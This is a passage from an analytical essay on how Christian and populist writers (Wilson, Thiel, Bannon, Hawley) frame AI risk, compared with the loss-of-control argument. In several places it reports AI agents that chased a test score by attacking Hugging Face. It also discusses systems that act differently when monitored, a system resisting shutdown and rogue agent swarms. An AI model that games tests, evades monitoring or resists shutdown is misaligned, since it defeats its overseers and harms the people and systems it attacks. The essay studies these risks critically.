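Wilson credits the machine with much more power. He recalls Augustine's account of pagans who made their idols appear to weep and bleed, and thinks AI will be far more convincing because it actually responds. When he asked the chatbot Grok to play the God of evangelical theology, it did so at length. Wilson argues that a made god will bear the imprint of its makers, who are sinners. He expects the singularity, the moment when AI supposedly outruns humanity, to be "demon-possessed", which he says will be far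 worse than a bug.

Unlike the Southern Baptist documents, this account includes something in the machine that works against its builders. The builders don't need to intend harm, because their ordinary sinfulness is enough. But the account attributes the machine's behavior to a demon instead of the training process, and developers can't test for demons or train them out, so Wilson's remedy is a reformation of Christian worship. He also draws on Revelation, which belongs with the end-times readings.

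### Why a machine doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous

The loss-of-control argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious. It assumes only that a system can "want" something in the sense that it steers reliably towards some result and finds ways around obstacles. A chess program does this without any desire to win, and it beats nearly everyone who plays it. The mere-tool view often rests on the argument, roughly, that AI can't be conscious, so it can't want anything, so it can't act against us. That argument is weak because it treats wanting only as an experience, like hunger.

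In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions and argues that danger depends mainly on intelligence. Making an existing AI conscious without changing its abilities would not make it better at harming anyone, and removing consciousness from a very capable system would leave its capabilities in place. VanRullen also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines analysing a program and finding that it will destroy the human race. Russell says that learning the program is also conscious "makes absolutely no difference" to that prediction.

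*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a system without consciousness could still be dangerous if it could tell when people were monitoring it and change its behaviour accordingly. Researchers can test for that ability without settling whether the system has inner experience.

People who are certain that AI isn't conscious can therefore still fear losing control of it. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes AIs as "internally hollow" and says they have no feelings or underlying motivations. He also says that controlling something more capable than all of humanity would be harder than anything people have ever faced. Training a model to believe it might be conscious would make this even harder, he adds, because it might then act as if it had rights to defend. That added risk would still come from the model's behaviour,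 whether or not it felt anything.

At a webinar in October 2026, the Indian theologian Vinay Samuel denied that AI could be conscious in the way humans are, according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*. But when he discussed reports that some AI systems had broken the rules their designers set, he connected them with the Bible's story of people disobeying God. So a Christian can keep a firm line between people and machines and still discuss machines that act outside those rules.

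Denying that a machine has a will can also lead people to misdescribe what it did. The National's *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026), an editorial in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, presented the attack on Hugging Face as "systems behaving exactly as they were designed to – by us". Explaining the attack doesn't require free will, and OpenAI did build agents that chased a score, but it never intended the attack. The word "designed" covers both the objective OpenAI chose and the behaviour that followed, which obscures the gap between them, known as misalignment.

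One better defence of the inference that a machine without consciousness can't take over draws on a point VanRullen concedes: the algorithms needed for consciousness might also be needed for very advanced intelligence. If so, a machine that could never be conscious could never become capable enough to take over. The evangelicals of 2019 can't easily use this defence because they already expect AI to far surpass many human abilities. Chancey can't easily use it either, because he allows that AI may already outperform any individual on several measures.

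The other defence concerns motive. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that an AI with good reason to believe it wasn't conscious would have less cause to resist being shut down, because it would have no suffering or death of its own to avoid. This is plausible, but the paper grants that alignment and safety problems would remain. A system might resist shutdown because it can't finish its task while it is off. Self-preservation also doesn't explain why some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing during the Hugging Face attack.

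Consciousness could make AI safer. VanRullen discusses the idea that empathy requires consciousness, so that a conscious machine might be more reluctant to hurt people. If so, a Christian who is sure that no machine will ever be conscious has slightly more reason to worry about AI.

Consciousness matters much more to the question of what people might owe a machine. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that a conscious system's claim to moral consideration is much harder to resist, especially if the system can suffer. This is probably one reason Christian writers are so careful to separate humans from machines. But they can do so without denying what AI can do. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* criticises Christians who "desperately attempt to prove" that AI doesn't really understand or reason. The essay bases human dignity on the image of God, and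 so do the Southern Baptists, who state that a person's worth doesn't depend on performance. If they are right, Christians can admit that a machine could outwit them without giving up their belief in human dignity.

### Christians who discuss a takeover directly

Some of the scientists and ministers who spoke to Evangelicals Now in September 2026 discussed what a machine might do on its own. David Watts called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth and doubted that superintelligence could replace humanity. It could do so only through robots, he said, and robots need electricity, which humans lived without for millennia. He thought superintelligent robots would probably split into factions and destroy one another, having learnt humanity's "know-how and selfishness" from the internet.

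His last point is surprisingly close to the original argument, because the robots pick up selfishness from their training even if nobody intends it. The rest is less convincing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies, and Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet didn't involve robots. Modern cities would suffer badly without electricity, and a war between superintelligent factions would endanger the people living among them.

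Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about AI companies that began urging caution just as their share prices looked shaky. He said people outside the companies had been urging caution for years. His suspicion is a reason to discount what the companies say, but not those earlier warnings, and he accepted that AI "potentially endangers much". Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, compared AI to the Tower of Babel, as David Wilkinson had, and found hope in the story because God's plans for humanity continue after it.

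In *Crossroads*, the religion columnist Terry Mattingly (2026) retells the story of HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The sequel explains that officials had ordered HAL to lie, which conflicted with its basic purpose of processing information without concealing it. This is a good popular illustration of misalignment, because the officials never wanted the crew dead. Mattingly then asks whether Anthropic's model Claude has free will and could choose to "sin". A reader who decides that it couldn't may feel reassured, but HAL would have killed its crew whether or not it had free will.

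The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI from January 2025, quotes the same psalm as Chancey and Wilson. It calls substituting a human artefact for God idolatry, and warns that AI may be more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or at least appears to. It concludes that people who deify AI are worshipping humanity and will become slaves to their own work. Like Chancey's account, this places the danger in the worshipper. But a separate passage on autonomous weapons reports some researchers' fear that such technology could threaten human survival, and says this danger demands serious attention. The Southern Baptist documents have no equivalent passage, though any Protestant committee could add one and keep its warning about worship.

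### The five questions

In most of these accounts, the worshipper, the user or the maker does the harm. Wilson is the main exception, and he attributes the harm to a demon.

In these accounts, AI usually causes harm because people trust it too much or use it unwisely. Either could explain how an AI gets power over people, but not why it would use that power in ways its makers didn't intend. The doctrine of sin is the most promising way to explain this. Chancey writes that AI amplifies the human tendency to deceive and manipulate because it learns from what people have written. That is one real source of bad behaviour, but a model trained only on the writing of virtuous people could still learn to cheat a badly designed test.

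The third question is the hardest for both frames. Protestants think that good intentions don't protect people from idolatry, and Wilson cites John Calvin's teaching that the human heart is a factory of idols. But a devout engineer might expect no salvation from AI, treat it strictly as a tool, and want to use it only to cure disease. This engineer is not committing idolatry and intends no misuse, so neither frame gives any reason to expect a disaster. According to the original argument, the engineer could still build a system that nobody can correct.

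The two accounts use different scales for severity. For a believer, idolatry can be worse than death, because it separates a person from God. Calling AI an idol can therefore be a grave warning without suggesting that everyone might die, and the passages about God's sovereignty can make a worldly catastrophe seem less likely. The mere-tool view sets no particular limit on the harm, which depends on the tool and its user.

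The remedies are repentance, better worship, wiser use and the human oversight that the 2019 signatories wanted. Wilson's idea of demoting an idol is the easiest to connect with the original remedy, because it means keeping AI under human authority. But it assumes that the owner will still be able to demote the AI. Isaiah's carpenter could have burned his god at any time. If people might not be able to destroy a superintelligence, they have to decide whether to build it at all. Moore and Rodriguez had addressed that decision in one sentence of their letter.

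## What do end-times readings do to AI risk and to AI governance?

Douglas Wilson's idea of a demon-possessed singularity comes partly from Revelation, the last book of the Bible. An end-times reading interprets AI or its governance through biblical prophecy about the last days. Some preachers who offer such readings think the danger is AI itself, while the investor Peter Thiel thinks it is the people who want the world to unite against AI. Christians who agree with Thiel have a religious reason to oppose much of what AI safety advocates want.

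### The beast, its image and its mark

In Revelation 13, a beast rises from the sea and gains authority over every tribe, people, language and nation. A second beast deceives people with miracles and tells them to make an image of the first. It gives the image breath so that the image can speak and have people killed for refusing to worship it. It also makes everyone take a mark on the right hand or the forehead, and nobody without the mark can buy or sell.

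The word "Antichrist" comes from elsewhere in the New Testament. Seen & Unseen's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* quotes a letter of John, who wrote that the spirit of the Antichrist was already in the world. Paul warned the Thessalonians about someone who would sit in God's temple and claim to be God. Many Christians have combined these figures into one future ruler of the world. Others take the beast to be imperial Rome, or a recurring pattern in history.

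The image of the beast in Revelation 13 is a better analogy for AI than the idols of Psalm 115, because it can speak and kill. But it does what the second beast made it to do, so the people it kills are victims of a tyrant with a very effective tool. A preacher could follow the chapter closely and describe an AI-powered dictatorship quite well without ever mentioning the risk that people lose control of AI.

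### AI as the beast, or as the beast's tool

Higgins's *AI Has a God Problem* (Wall Street Journal, October 2026) opens with a sermon on Revelation at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Pastor Joseph Hutchinson told the congregation of about 150, "AI wants to be God." Hutchinson, 74, has preached for roughly fifty years. Members of the congregation had been asking him about AI, and he said they were more anxious about it than about wars or the economy.

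Hutchinson attributes the ambition to the AI rather than to its owners, which the Southern Baptist documents never did. But the motive differs from the one in the original argument, in which a misaligned system might seize power for a mundane purpose, such as getting a passing grade on a test, without seeking worship.

Endtime Ministries, which interprets the news through prophecy, emphasizes human power more. *The Race to Build a God?* links Mark Zuckerberg's warning against concentrating AI in a few powerful institutions with Lucifer's rebellion in the Book of Isaiah. *Oxford Scholar Warns of AI's Spiritual and Societal Risks* reports mathematician and Christian apologist John Lennox's concern that AI could become a tool for manipulation, surveillance and totalitarian control. In this reading, AI is the obedient image of Revelation 13, and the danger is concentration of power.

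Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, used a related image when he told Jon Stokes, for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), "We are summoning the demon." He added that nobody can reverse the process once it has gone far enough. This image preserves more of the original concern, because a summoned demon has a will its summoner didn't give it and may not leave when told to. Stokes, a Christian who builds AI software and doesn't believe in superintelligence, compares such talk to boys frightening each other with ghost stories around a campfire.

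Hutchinson noticed that when other people predict doom, listeners think "the preacher must have been right". Some congregations therefore hear warnings from AI researchers as confirmation of prophecy. They may listen to researchers they would otherwise have ignored, but they could believe the warning without learning anything about how developers train AI or why it is hard to correct.

### Thiel's argument

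Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, whose data systems American defence and intelligence agencies use. He explained his view at length in the Hoover Institution's *Part II* (2024), an interview from a year before the lectures that made his view famous. He begins with a plot hole in two old stories, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the other by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, an Antichrist comes to rule the world, but neither story gives a convincing reason for the world to submit. In Thiel's summary, the Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches and nobody can remember a word of them.

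Thiel thinks that nuclear weapons made it plausible for a ruler to win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering to prevent it, because after 1945 people could imagine the destruction of everything. His interviewer, Peter Robinson, offered a modern example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that dangerous technologies call for effective global governance. Thiel replied that stopping anyone from programming a dangerous AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere." In his view, a government that could do this would have no rival to check it, its subjects would have nowhere to escape to, and it would probably charge very high taxes.

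He treats the danger from AI as real. In *Apocalypse Now* (2024), the first half of the Hoover Institution conversation, he argued that AI and nuclear weapons have apocalyptic potential. He objects to the slogan "one world or none", from an American film of 1946, because it leaves only one acceptable answer. If people instead ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?", both answers are bad, so they have to look for a third. In this form, the argument is a reasonable warning about a trade-off.

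Thiel became more accusatory in the four lectures he gave in San Francisco in September 2025 for ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian technology group. He said that in earlier centuries the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist, but today it is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science." Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that he gave as examples the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to found the field of AI safety and whose work Thiel had once funded. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he called Thunberg, Yudkowsky, and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government.

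Thiel took the lectures to Paris and Rome in early 2026. In July he and Sam Wolfe published a second essay on the subject in First Things, a religious journal. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the legionnaires in this account are naive rather than wicked, and don't know whom they are serving. The essay's chief suspect is a similarly mild figure, Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a shared ethic for the sake of peace. In the extract in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), Thiel suggests that Pope Benedict XVI privately saw the Antichrist in Küng.

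In *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, Tuddenham (2026) reports that Thiel, speaking in Nashville that autumn, accused the two men of using AI's unpopularity to boost their own popularity. He also said that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many of the people who work on AI. By then Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had publicly backed him, so Thiel's logic would seem to make them legionnaires too.

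### When oversight becomes the threat

Advocates who want inspections, a slowdown or a ban often want them to be international, because a country that stopped alone could lose to one that carried on. Thiel and Wolfe see this international coordination as a danger in itself. They treat worldwide treaties, harmonised rules and coordinated AI moratoriums as the machinery that a future Antichrist would need.

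End-times readings also change how people judge evidence of AI risk. If the Antichrist wins power by frightening people, then a more frightening warning is more suspicious, however good the reasons for it. A researcher who found strong proof that a model was escaping control would look more like a legionnaire of the Antichrist than a researcher who found nothing. Lichtenberg objects that nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith once its supporters are accused of serving the Antichrist.

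An ordinary disagreement about how dangerous AI is lies behind the theology, and prophecy can't settle it. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's reasoning for effective altruists, attributes to him the premise that the threat from AI "isn't that big", because AI will not change the world very much. On this account, regulating AI would be harmful because AI is the only likely source of growth in the near future, and people in a stagnant economy fight over what there is. If the premise is right, even a small step towards world government isn't worth taking. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk, more than 10 per cent within ten years, is closer to the truth, giving some inspectors narrow powers seems well worth the drawbacks.

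Thiel also argues for putting the Antichrist first because everyone already worries about Armageddon, while hardly anyone worries about a world state. That neglect is a good reason to give a world state more thought, but it doesn't make one more likely or more harmful. He also told Robinson that a world state might arrive and fail, and that "somehow the AI still goes mad." So he accepts that people could lose control of AI under a world state, but he says much less about how to prevent that without one.

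An AI treaty also would not necessarily lead to world government. States have signed arms treaties for decades and kept their own armies, taxes and borders. Training the most powerful models takes enormous data centres, which inspectors could monitor without reading anyone's keystrokes. Thiel's worry would be more plausible if dangerous models became cheap to train, because inspectors would then have to look almost everywhere. Any treaty would also need China's participation, and even Bernie Sanders and Bannon, who both criticise the AI companies, disagree about China.

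Thiel improves on the original argument in one respect. People who want a global halt should explain who would enforce it, who would watch the enforcers and how their powers would end, and many of them say little about this. His advice on trade suggests an answer. He told Robinson that countries should negotiate trade treaties but send negotiators who don't believe in free trade and will fight over every term. By the same reasoning, people who dread a world government would be excellent negotiators for an AI treaty. The idea of legionnaires of the Antichrist makes them harder to recruit, because few people would want to negotiate for a side described that way.

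### Christian objections to Thiel

Thiel's favourite proof text is 1 Thessalonians 5:3, from which he takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety". Arc Magazine objects that he misreads the passage, in which Paul writes that sudden destruction will come while people are saying "peace and safety" and doesn't mention an Antichrist. The verse fits complacent people at least as well as frightened ones, so a preacher could easily use it against anyone who calls AI takeover a hoax.

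Solovyov's story is also an awkward source for Thiel. Its Antichrist is a humanitarian who brings peace, as Thiel says. But the Christians in the story expose him by asking what he believes about Christ, which he can't answer, rather than by pointing to his support for regulation.

Other Christians accept the warning and apply it to Thiel. In The Washington Stand's *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026), Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer at the conservative Family Research Council, agrees that the Antichrist may come as a comforting administrator who promises safety from catastrophe. He faults Thiel for leaving Palantir out of his warning, since its systems are among the West's most powerful instruments of surveillance. Smiley attended the Nashville lectures, where guards confiscated notebooks and Bibles at the door. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*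 (2026), he concludes that Thiel made a case for himself as a candidate for Antichrist, because he has the wealth, influence and technology to help a state watch its citizens.

Thiel's self-interest doesn't prove his argument wrong, just as an AI company's self-interest doesn't discredit its call for rules. But the accusation is easily redirected. In San Francisco, Thiel connected the mark of the beast to financial surveillance and complained that it had become hard to hide one's money. Smiley applies the same prophecy to a surveillance company. Both can find support in Revelation, which describes a world ruler and a system of control but gives no guidance on whether to fear the regulator or the contractor.

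### Does prophecy make people give up?

Christians who expect the world to end soon might see little point in protecting it. *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism* recounts a joke by the pastor Mark Driscoll that ended "So yes, I drive an SUV". Critics accused him of treating creation as disposable. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) found that Americans who believe in Christian end-times theology were less likely than other Americans to support policies to limit global warming.

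They explain this by time horizons, or how far ahead people look when they judge what is good for society. Climate policy costs money now and brings most of its benefits decades later, so someone who doubts that those decades will come has less reason to pay for it.

This finding makes fatalism about AI plausible but doesn't establish it. Barker and Bearce compared people who already held different beliefs, so some other difference between them could explain part of the gap. The time-horizon explanation should also be weaker for AI. Jacob Coxon warned of a catastrophe by the end of this decade, which a Christian who expects the Second Coming in thirty years would still have reason to prevent. Some believers may have opposed climate policy because they associate global agreements with the Antichrist. That motive would apply fully to AI, and unlike fatalism, it might lead someone who believes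 Thiel to campaign against a treaty.

But a 2011 survey, also in *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism*, found that 67 per cent of white evangelicals took the severity of recent natural disasters as evidence of the end times, and 52 per cent took it as evidence of climate change. These figures total 119 per cent, so at least 19 per cent accepted both explanations. For them, seeing a sign of the end didn't rule out an ordinary cause that people could do something about.

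Several Christian writers base a duty to act on their beliefs about how history ends. Writing about climate change in *Apocalypse Soon* (2018), Hannah Malcolm, then training for the Anglican priesthood, said that Christians have always expected the world as they know it to end but have also testified to renewal. She called on them to renew the earth. Maginnis notes that Jesus warned of deception in the last days to encourage discernment, not paralysis. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, writes in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026) that "we must shape AI before it shapes us," though he doesn't argue from prophecy.

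Joseph Mattera draws more on prophecy in *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), an opinion article for The Christian Post. He cites Jesus's promise in Matthew 24 that God will cut the days of disaster short, since otherwise nobody would survive, and notes that Revelation ends with a renewed creation, not with machines ruling over ruins. He says more explicitly than the Southern Baptists did in 2019 that AI will not exterminate humanity, because God won't allow it. But he grants that people could still cause enormous devastation, and he insists that God made them stewards of creation, not its owners. He writes that no company or government has the moral authority to decide whether the human race should continue. A Christian who rejects the possibility of extinction could still use that argument against a company that was risking everyone's lives.

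In a podcast covered by The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), the British theologian N. T. Wright answered a listener who feared that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence and wondered whether her faith was too weak. Wright recalled the fear of nuclear war in the 1950s and pointed out that the world's powers had agreed to prevent it. He said that God gives people responsibility for the world and that Christians should refuse to let AI take over that responsibility, which is a good answer to the passive kind of loss of control. He called the identity of the Antichrist "a very American question" that comes from dispensationalism, a Protestant system of interpretation with a detailed timetable for the last days. Thiel sees the fear of nuclear war as the Antichrist's opportunity, while Wright treats it as a case in which frightened governments cooperated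 successfully.

### A website built on Revelation

One advocate tried to persuade Christians to take AI risk seriously with a website that drew on Revelation. When effective altruists discussed the idea, the Christians who replied were discouraging. One, who had grown up evangelical and become Catholic, said that such an introduction to AI risk would have made the subject harder to take seriously. People can already claim to be Jesus without bringing on the end times, and a chatbot that made the claim would be no more convincing. Many evangelicals have also seen preachers tie Revelation to current events and have learned to be wary of it, especially when it comes with a call to action that isn't in the text.

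A second Christian thought the AI risk and end-times stories didn't match, because believers who study the end times expect a battle between God and a very personal Satan, and a killer AI would seem to them more like a giant meteor. The comparison leaves out part of the original argument, which is that an AI could look for ways around obstacles. But the gap between the stories is real, and Hutchinson closed it only by giving the machine a wish to be God.

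The former evangelical's most serious objection was that it is dishonest for people who don't believe in Revelation to use it to steer those who do, and that thoughtful Christians would notice. The advocate promised to consider dropping the approach. Two or three replies are too few to generalize from, and another participant thought the huge number of evangelicals made the effort worthwhile. The objection doesn't apply to Hutchinson, who believes what he preaches.

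### The five questions

End-times readings of AI risk disagree about what causes the harm. Hutchinson blames the AI itself, Endtime Ministries largely blames the people who control it, and Thiel blames the government that promises protection from it. Only Hutchinson's answer is close to that of the original AI risk message.

None of these accounts describes how training goes wrong. The preachers' route runs through deception, worship or surveillance, and Thiel's runs through fear.

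The third answer changes surprisingly little in end-times readings. A prophecy can be fulfilled whatever the character of the people building AI, so even a devout engineer could help to bring the beast into the world. Thiel also believes one of the original argument's most distinctive claims, that well-meaning people can cause a catastrophe, but he applies it to the people who make that argument and want to stop AI.

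The disaster in Revelation is enormous but temporary, because Christ defeats the beast. The original argument about AI risk includes no such rescue, and extinction would be permanent. Thiel fears a world state more than most people do because it, too, could be very hard to escape.

The preachers and Thiel disagree about the remedy. A congregation that thinks AI is the beast may pray, refuse to use it or support a ban, and nothing in Revelation 13 prevents its members from asking Congress for a way to shut AI down. Members who followed Thiel instead would first have to ask whether the power to shut AI down belonged to the Antichrist.

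## Does blaming a transhumanist elite leave the machine out?

Peter Thiel suspects that people who want to stop AI are helping the Antichrist. Truthdig's *Machine Learning MAGA* reports that Steve Bannon instead places the Antichrist in the laboratories, where he says it "is actually being built today". On his podcast, *War Room*, Bannon describes the builders as a small class of very rich unbelievers who want to take humanity beyond its natural limits. Senator Josh Hawley and the writer Joe Allen tell similar stories.

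These stories mix three claims: that the builders have too much power, that they hold an anti-human creed, and that they may lose control of the machine. Only the third belongs to the loss-of-control argument. A person can consistently believe all three, but people who make the first two usually assume that AI will obey. An oligarch can't rule a country through AI, or use it to remake humanity, unless the AI does what the oligarch wants.

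### Hawley and the common man

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, spoke at the National Conservatism Conference on 4 September 2025, the same conference where Geoffrey Miller called superintelligence a false god. Later that day, WORLD noted, President Trump sat beside Mark Zuckerberg at an event nearby. Hawley had just announced a Senate investigation into Zuckerberg's company, Meta.

Hawley begins with Gilgamesh, the king in the Mesopotamian epic who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He thinks the "tech barons of Silicon Valley" are looking for the same thing. He traces their creed to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that he believed in transhumanism. Huxley also wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley takes "a few of us" as a sign that transhumanists want a superior few to transcend humanity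 and rule everyone else. This reading is harsh, because Huxley also hoped in the essay that humanity as a whole would transcend itself. But Huxley was a leading eugenicist, so Hawley's suspicion isn't far-fetched.

Hawley then argues that America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. He says transhumanism denies that worth and AI threatens that liberty. He concludes that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025) also excerpts this line. He says every innovation of the past twenty years has moved power "from us to them". If nobody redirects AI, he expects a caste system in which genetically modified people rule over the rest.

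The speech therefore makes the claims about power and creed, but nothing in the prepared text suggests that AI might escape its makers. Even Hawley's most relevant proposal is about the makers. He wants the government to inspect all frontier AI systems, meaning the most advanced ones, to learn what "the tech titans plan to build and deploy." An inspector could learn that from the company's plans, but assessing the risk of losing control would require finding out what the system does that nobody planned. Anyone with proper access to the system could do both, so the proposal is more useful than Hawley's stated reason for it suggests.

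Hawley also says that "AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals whatever its boosters may believe." On this view, a company that only wanted to cut its wage bill could help bring about Huxley's future. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid technological progress, accused Hawley of treating AI as mostly a plot by Silicon Valley elites. He does spend much of the speech on their motives, but the process described in the quoted sentence doesn't require a plot. It resembles passive loss of control, except that in Hawley's version tech barons gain the power and keep it.

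The omission is in Hawley's speech, but not in everything he has said. In September 2026 he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender quotes their letter, in which they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt that such agents could wreak havoc on the country's computer systems. In that sentence they attribute the damage to the agents and don't mention the tech barons.

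### Bannon, Allen and Bovard

Bannon makes all three claims. He made the claim about power when he told Jon Stokes of Blaze Media that the basic question is who controls the country, and whether the "tech bros" or the American people will "run the deal". He made the claim about creed in a podcast episode quoted by Salon. There he called the builders "the most irresponsible people" and said they were working first for their own eternal life, because they reject the beliefs of the Judeo-Christian West, and also for money and power.

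Bannon's image of summoning a demon comes closest to the claim about escape. Elon Musk, whom Bannon attacks, used the same phrase in a 2014 interview, as Salon recalls. Bannon also gave Stokes a quote that he attributed to the tech oligarchs, predicting that AI will make all the decisions in less than ten years. The speaker had then added, "Let's just hope it's good AI." Bannon offered this as evidence of how much is at stake, and it is good evidence, because a person who can only hope that the AI is good doesn't expect to control it.

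It is harder to tell how Bannon himself connects the claims. After describing the irresponsible people and their motives, he said "It must be stopped," which could mean the technology or their control of it. He has feuded with Musk for years and has urged Trump to nationalise Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Salon suggests that AI may be another part of that feud. A regular listener would certainly learn that Bannon doesn't want Musk to build superintelligence, but might not learn whether he thinks anyone should build it.

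Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for *War Room*, told Salon that Bannon doesn't mean it literally when he calls the AI bosses horsemen of the apocalypse. Allen thinks Bannon is much more literal about transhumanism being a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, more so than Allen himself would be. War Room Books published Allen's book, *Dark Aeon*, in 2023. The publisher's advertising presents the builders as "globalists", an elite with no loyalty to any nation, whose plans reach from Silicon Valley to China.

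Allen defines transhumanism much more broadly than Hawley does. In a passage that the library service OverDrive quotes, he calls it "the great merger of humankind with the Machine" and says it currently consists of billions of people using smartphones. By that definition nearly everyone takes part, so it is hard to separate a virtuous people from a corrupt elite. His newsletter essay *Techno-Religion Will Snare the Unbeliever* traces the impulse to a godless picture of the universe. Religion has faded in rich countries, and faith in technology can take its place. An engineer could absorb that picture of the universe without being wicked or even noticing.

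The description of *Dark Aeon* also says that Allen confronts the paradox of "good people constructing a digital abomination." That phrase answers the third of the five questions nearly as well as the original argument does, since it implies that good builders wouldn't prevent the disaster. But the reason is partly different, because if the merger itself is the abomination, it would still be one if every machine worked perfectly and every user was happy. The book also deals with machines that don't work as intended. Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Dark Aeon* says that it ends up exploring the threat of runaway AI.

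Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy advocate who spoke at the same conference as Hawley, makes the claim about creed in the fiercest language. She told the audience that transhumanism came "straight from the pathetic boardrooms of hell" and quoted the serpent's promise in Genesis that people will be as gods. Yet she welcomes AI as a tool and wants America to keep developing it and stay ahead of its adversaries. Stokes reports that Bovard worries less about superintelligence and extinction than about chatbots as portals for demonic influence. Someone who heard only the line about hell would probably think she wanted AI stopped.

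### How much of the accusation is true?

Much of the case against a transhumanist elite is true. People choose to build these systems, and those who make the largest decisions work for a handful of companies. The original argument tends to describe training as something that just happens, and its critics on the right are correct to ask who decided to do it. They are also correct that some prominent technologists hold remarkable beliefs. Truthdig's essay is as hostile to Bannon as to Silicon Valley, but it largely supports his description. It cites Musk's company Neuralink, which aims to join brains to AI, and quotes the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson: "We are creating God in the form of superintelligence."

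Christian writers had noticed this too. In *Moore to the Point*, Russell Moore (2025) recalled that the futurist Ray Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists. Moore, a columnist at Christianity Today, led the Southern Baptists' ethics commission when it released the 2019 statement. He is not the Johnnie Moore who wrote to Trump. The Colson Center, an evangelical organisation, cites John Lennox's view that it isn't alarmist to say that some leading AI pioneers openly support transhumanism. The Center adds that Christians can say this without denying AI's legitimate uses.

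The beliefs Hawley and Bannon point to could increase the risk of losing control of AI. A developer who thinks machines are humanity's rightful successors has less reason to insist on a way to shut them down, and might release a dangerous system on purpose. A developer who expects AI to abolish death may accept risks that most people would refuse. According to the original argument, careful people with good motives could still fail, but that is no reason to ignore motives.

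Populists who blame a transhumanist elite go wrong when they treat the people building AI as one group with one creed. Stokes says that many people who work in AI dislike transhumanism. He adds that populists lump together Zuckerberg, Musk, Altman, Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen, even though several of them are feuding in public. The word "globalist" fits Thiel especially badly, because he fears world government more than almost anyone.

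Blaming a transhumanist elite also implicates people who have warned about losing control of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the loss-of-control argument, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Truthdig notes that many transhumanists think a badly made superintelligence would almost certainly destroy the world, and that they basically agree with Bannon here. An audience that has learned to reject whatever transhumanists say would have to reject this warning too. Miller created the same problem when he put "Rationalists" on his list.

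Another weakness of the claim about creed is that it assumes the creed will get into the machine. Stokes makes the best case for this assumption. Companies hire people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce the answers they prefer. OpenAI researchers wrote that one such procedure matched the model to the preferences of its labellers and researchers, not to human values in general. Stokes reasonably objects to a few unelected people setting the moral tone for everyone else's chatbot. But a transhumanist developer can also end up with a misaligned model that doesn't share the developer's values. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Nobody had taught them to despise ordinary people, and teaching them to admire ordinary people might not have prevented the attack.

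### What if the builders were patriots?

If the only problem with AI is the character of the people building it, the solution is to have better people build it. The BlazeTV host Steve Deace comes close to saying this in *The Real AI Danger Is Not Godless Machines but Godless Men*. He argues that technology magnifies the character of whoever possesses it, and that a nuclear weapon in the hands of a responsible nation differs from one in the hands of "genocidal maniacs". He thinks AI may become a tool for human flourishing if Americans pursue it with humility and restraint, as people made in God's image.

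Deace is right about nuclear weapons, because a warhead stays in its silo until someone launches it, so what happens depends mostly on the owner's character. The owner's character matters much less if an AI is pursuing something its owner never intended. Deace does allow for restraint, writing that "possibility is not permission," so a truly humble builder might decide not to build. But the article's contrast between machines and men still encourages readers to think that a godly company could safely go ahead.

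Many conservatives already liked some AI builders and politicians. When Vice President JD Vance announced a golden age of American AI in Paris, a Blaze Media column called it "a huge breath of fresh air" after what it described as the Biden administration's technology despotism. The columnist granted that "AI doomers" were right to fear human servitude to "increasingly alien machines", but thought they were wrong to respond by hating AI. Vance's speech changed the politics around the technology, but not how developers train models or whether they can correct them.

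Bannon and Bovard are less likely to make this mistake because neither trusts the technologists on their own side. Bovard told Stokes that she didn't want Thiel to lead her coalition because he doesn't share her values. That objection would keep her from handing AI to Thiel, but it wouldn't apply to a company run by people who did share her values.

### The America First letter

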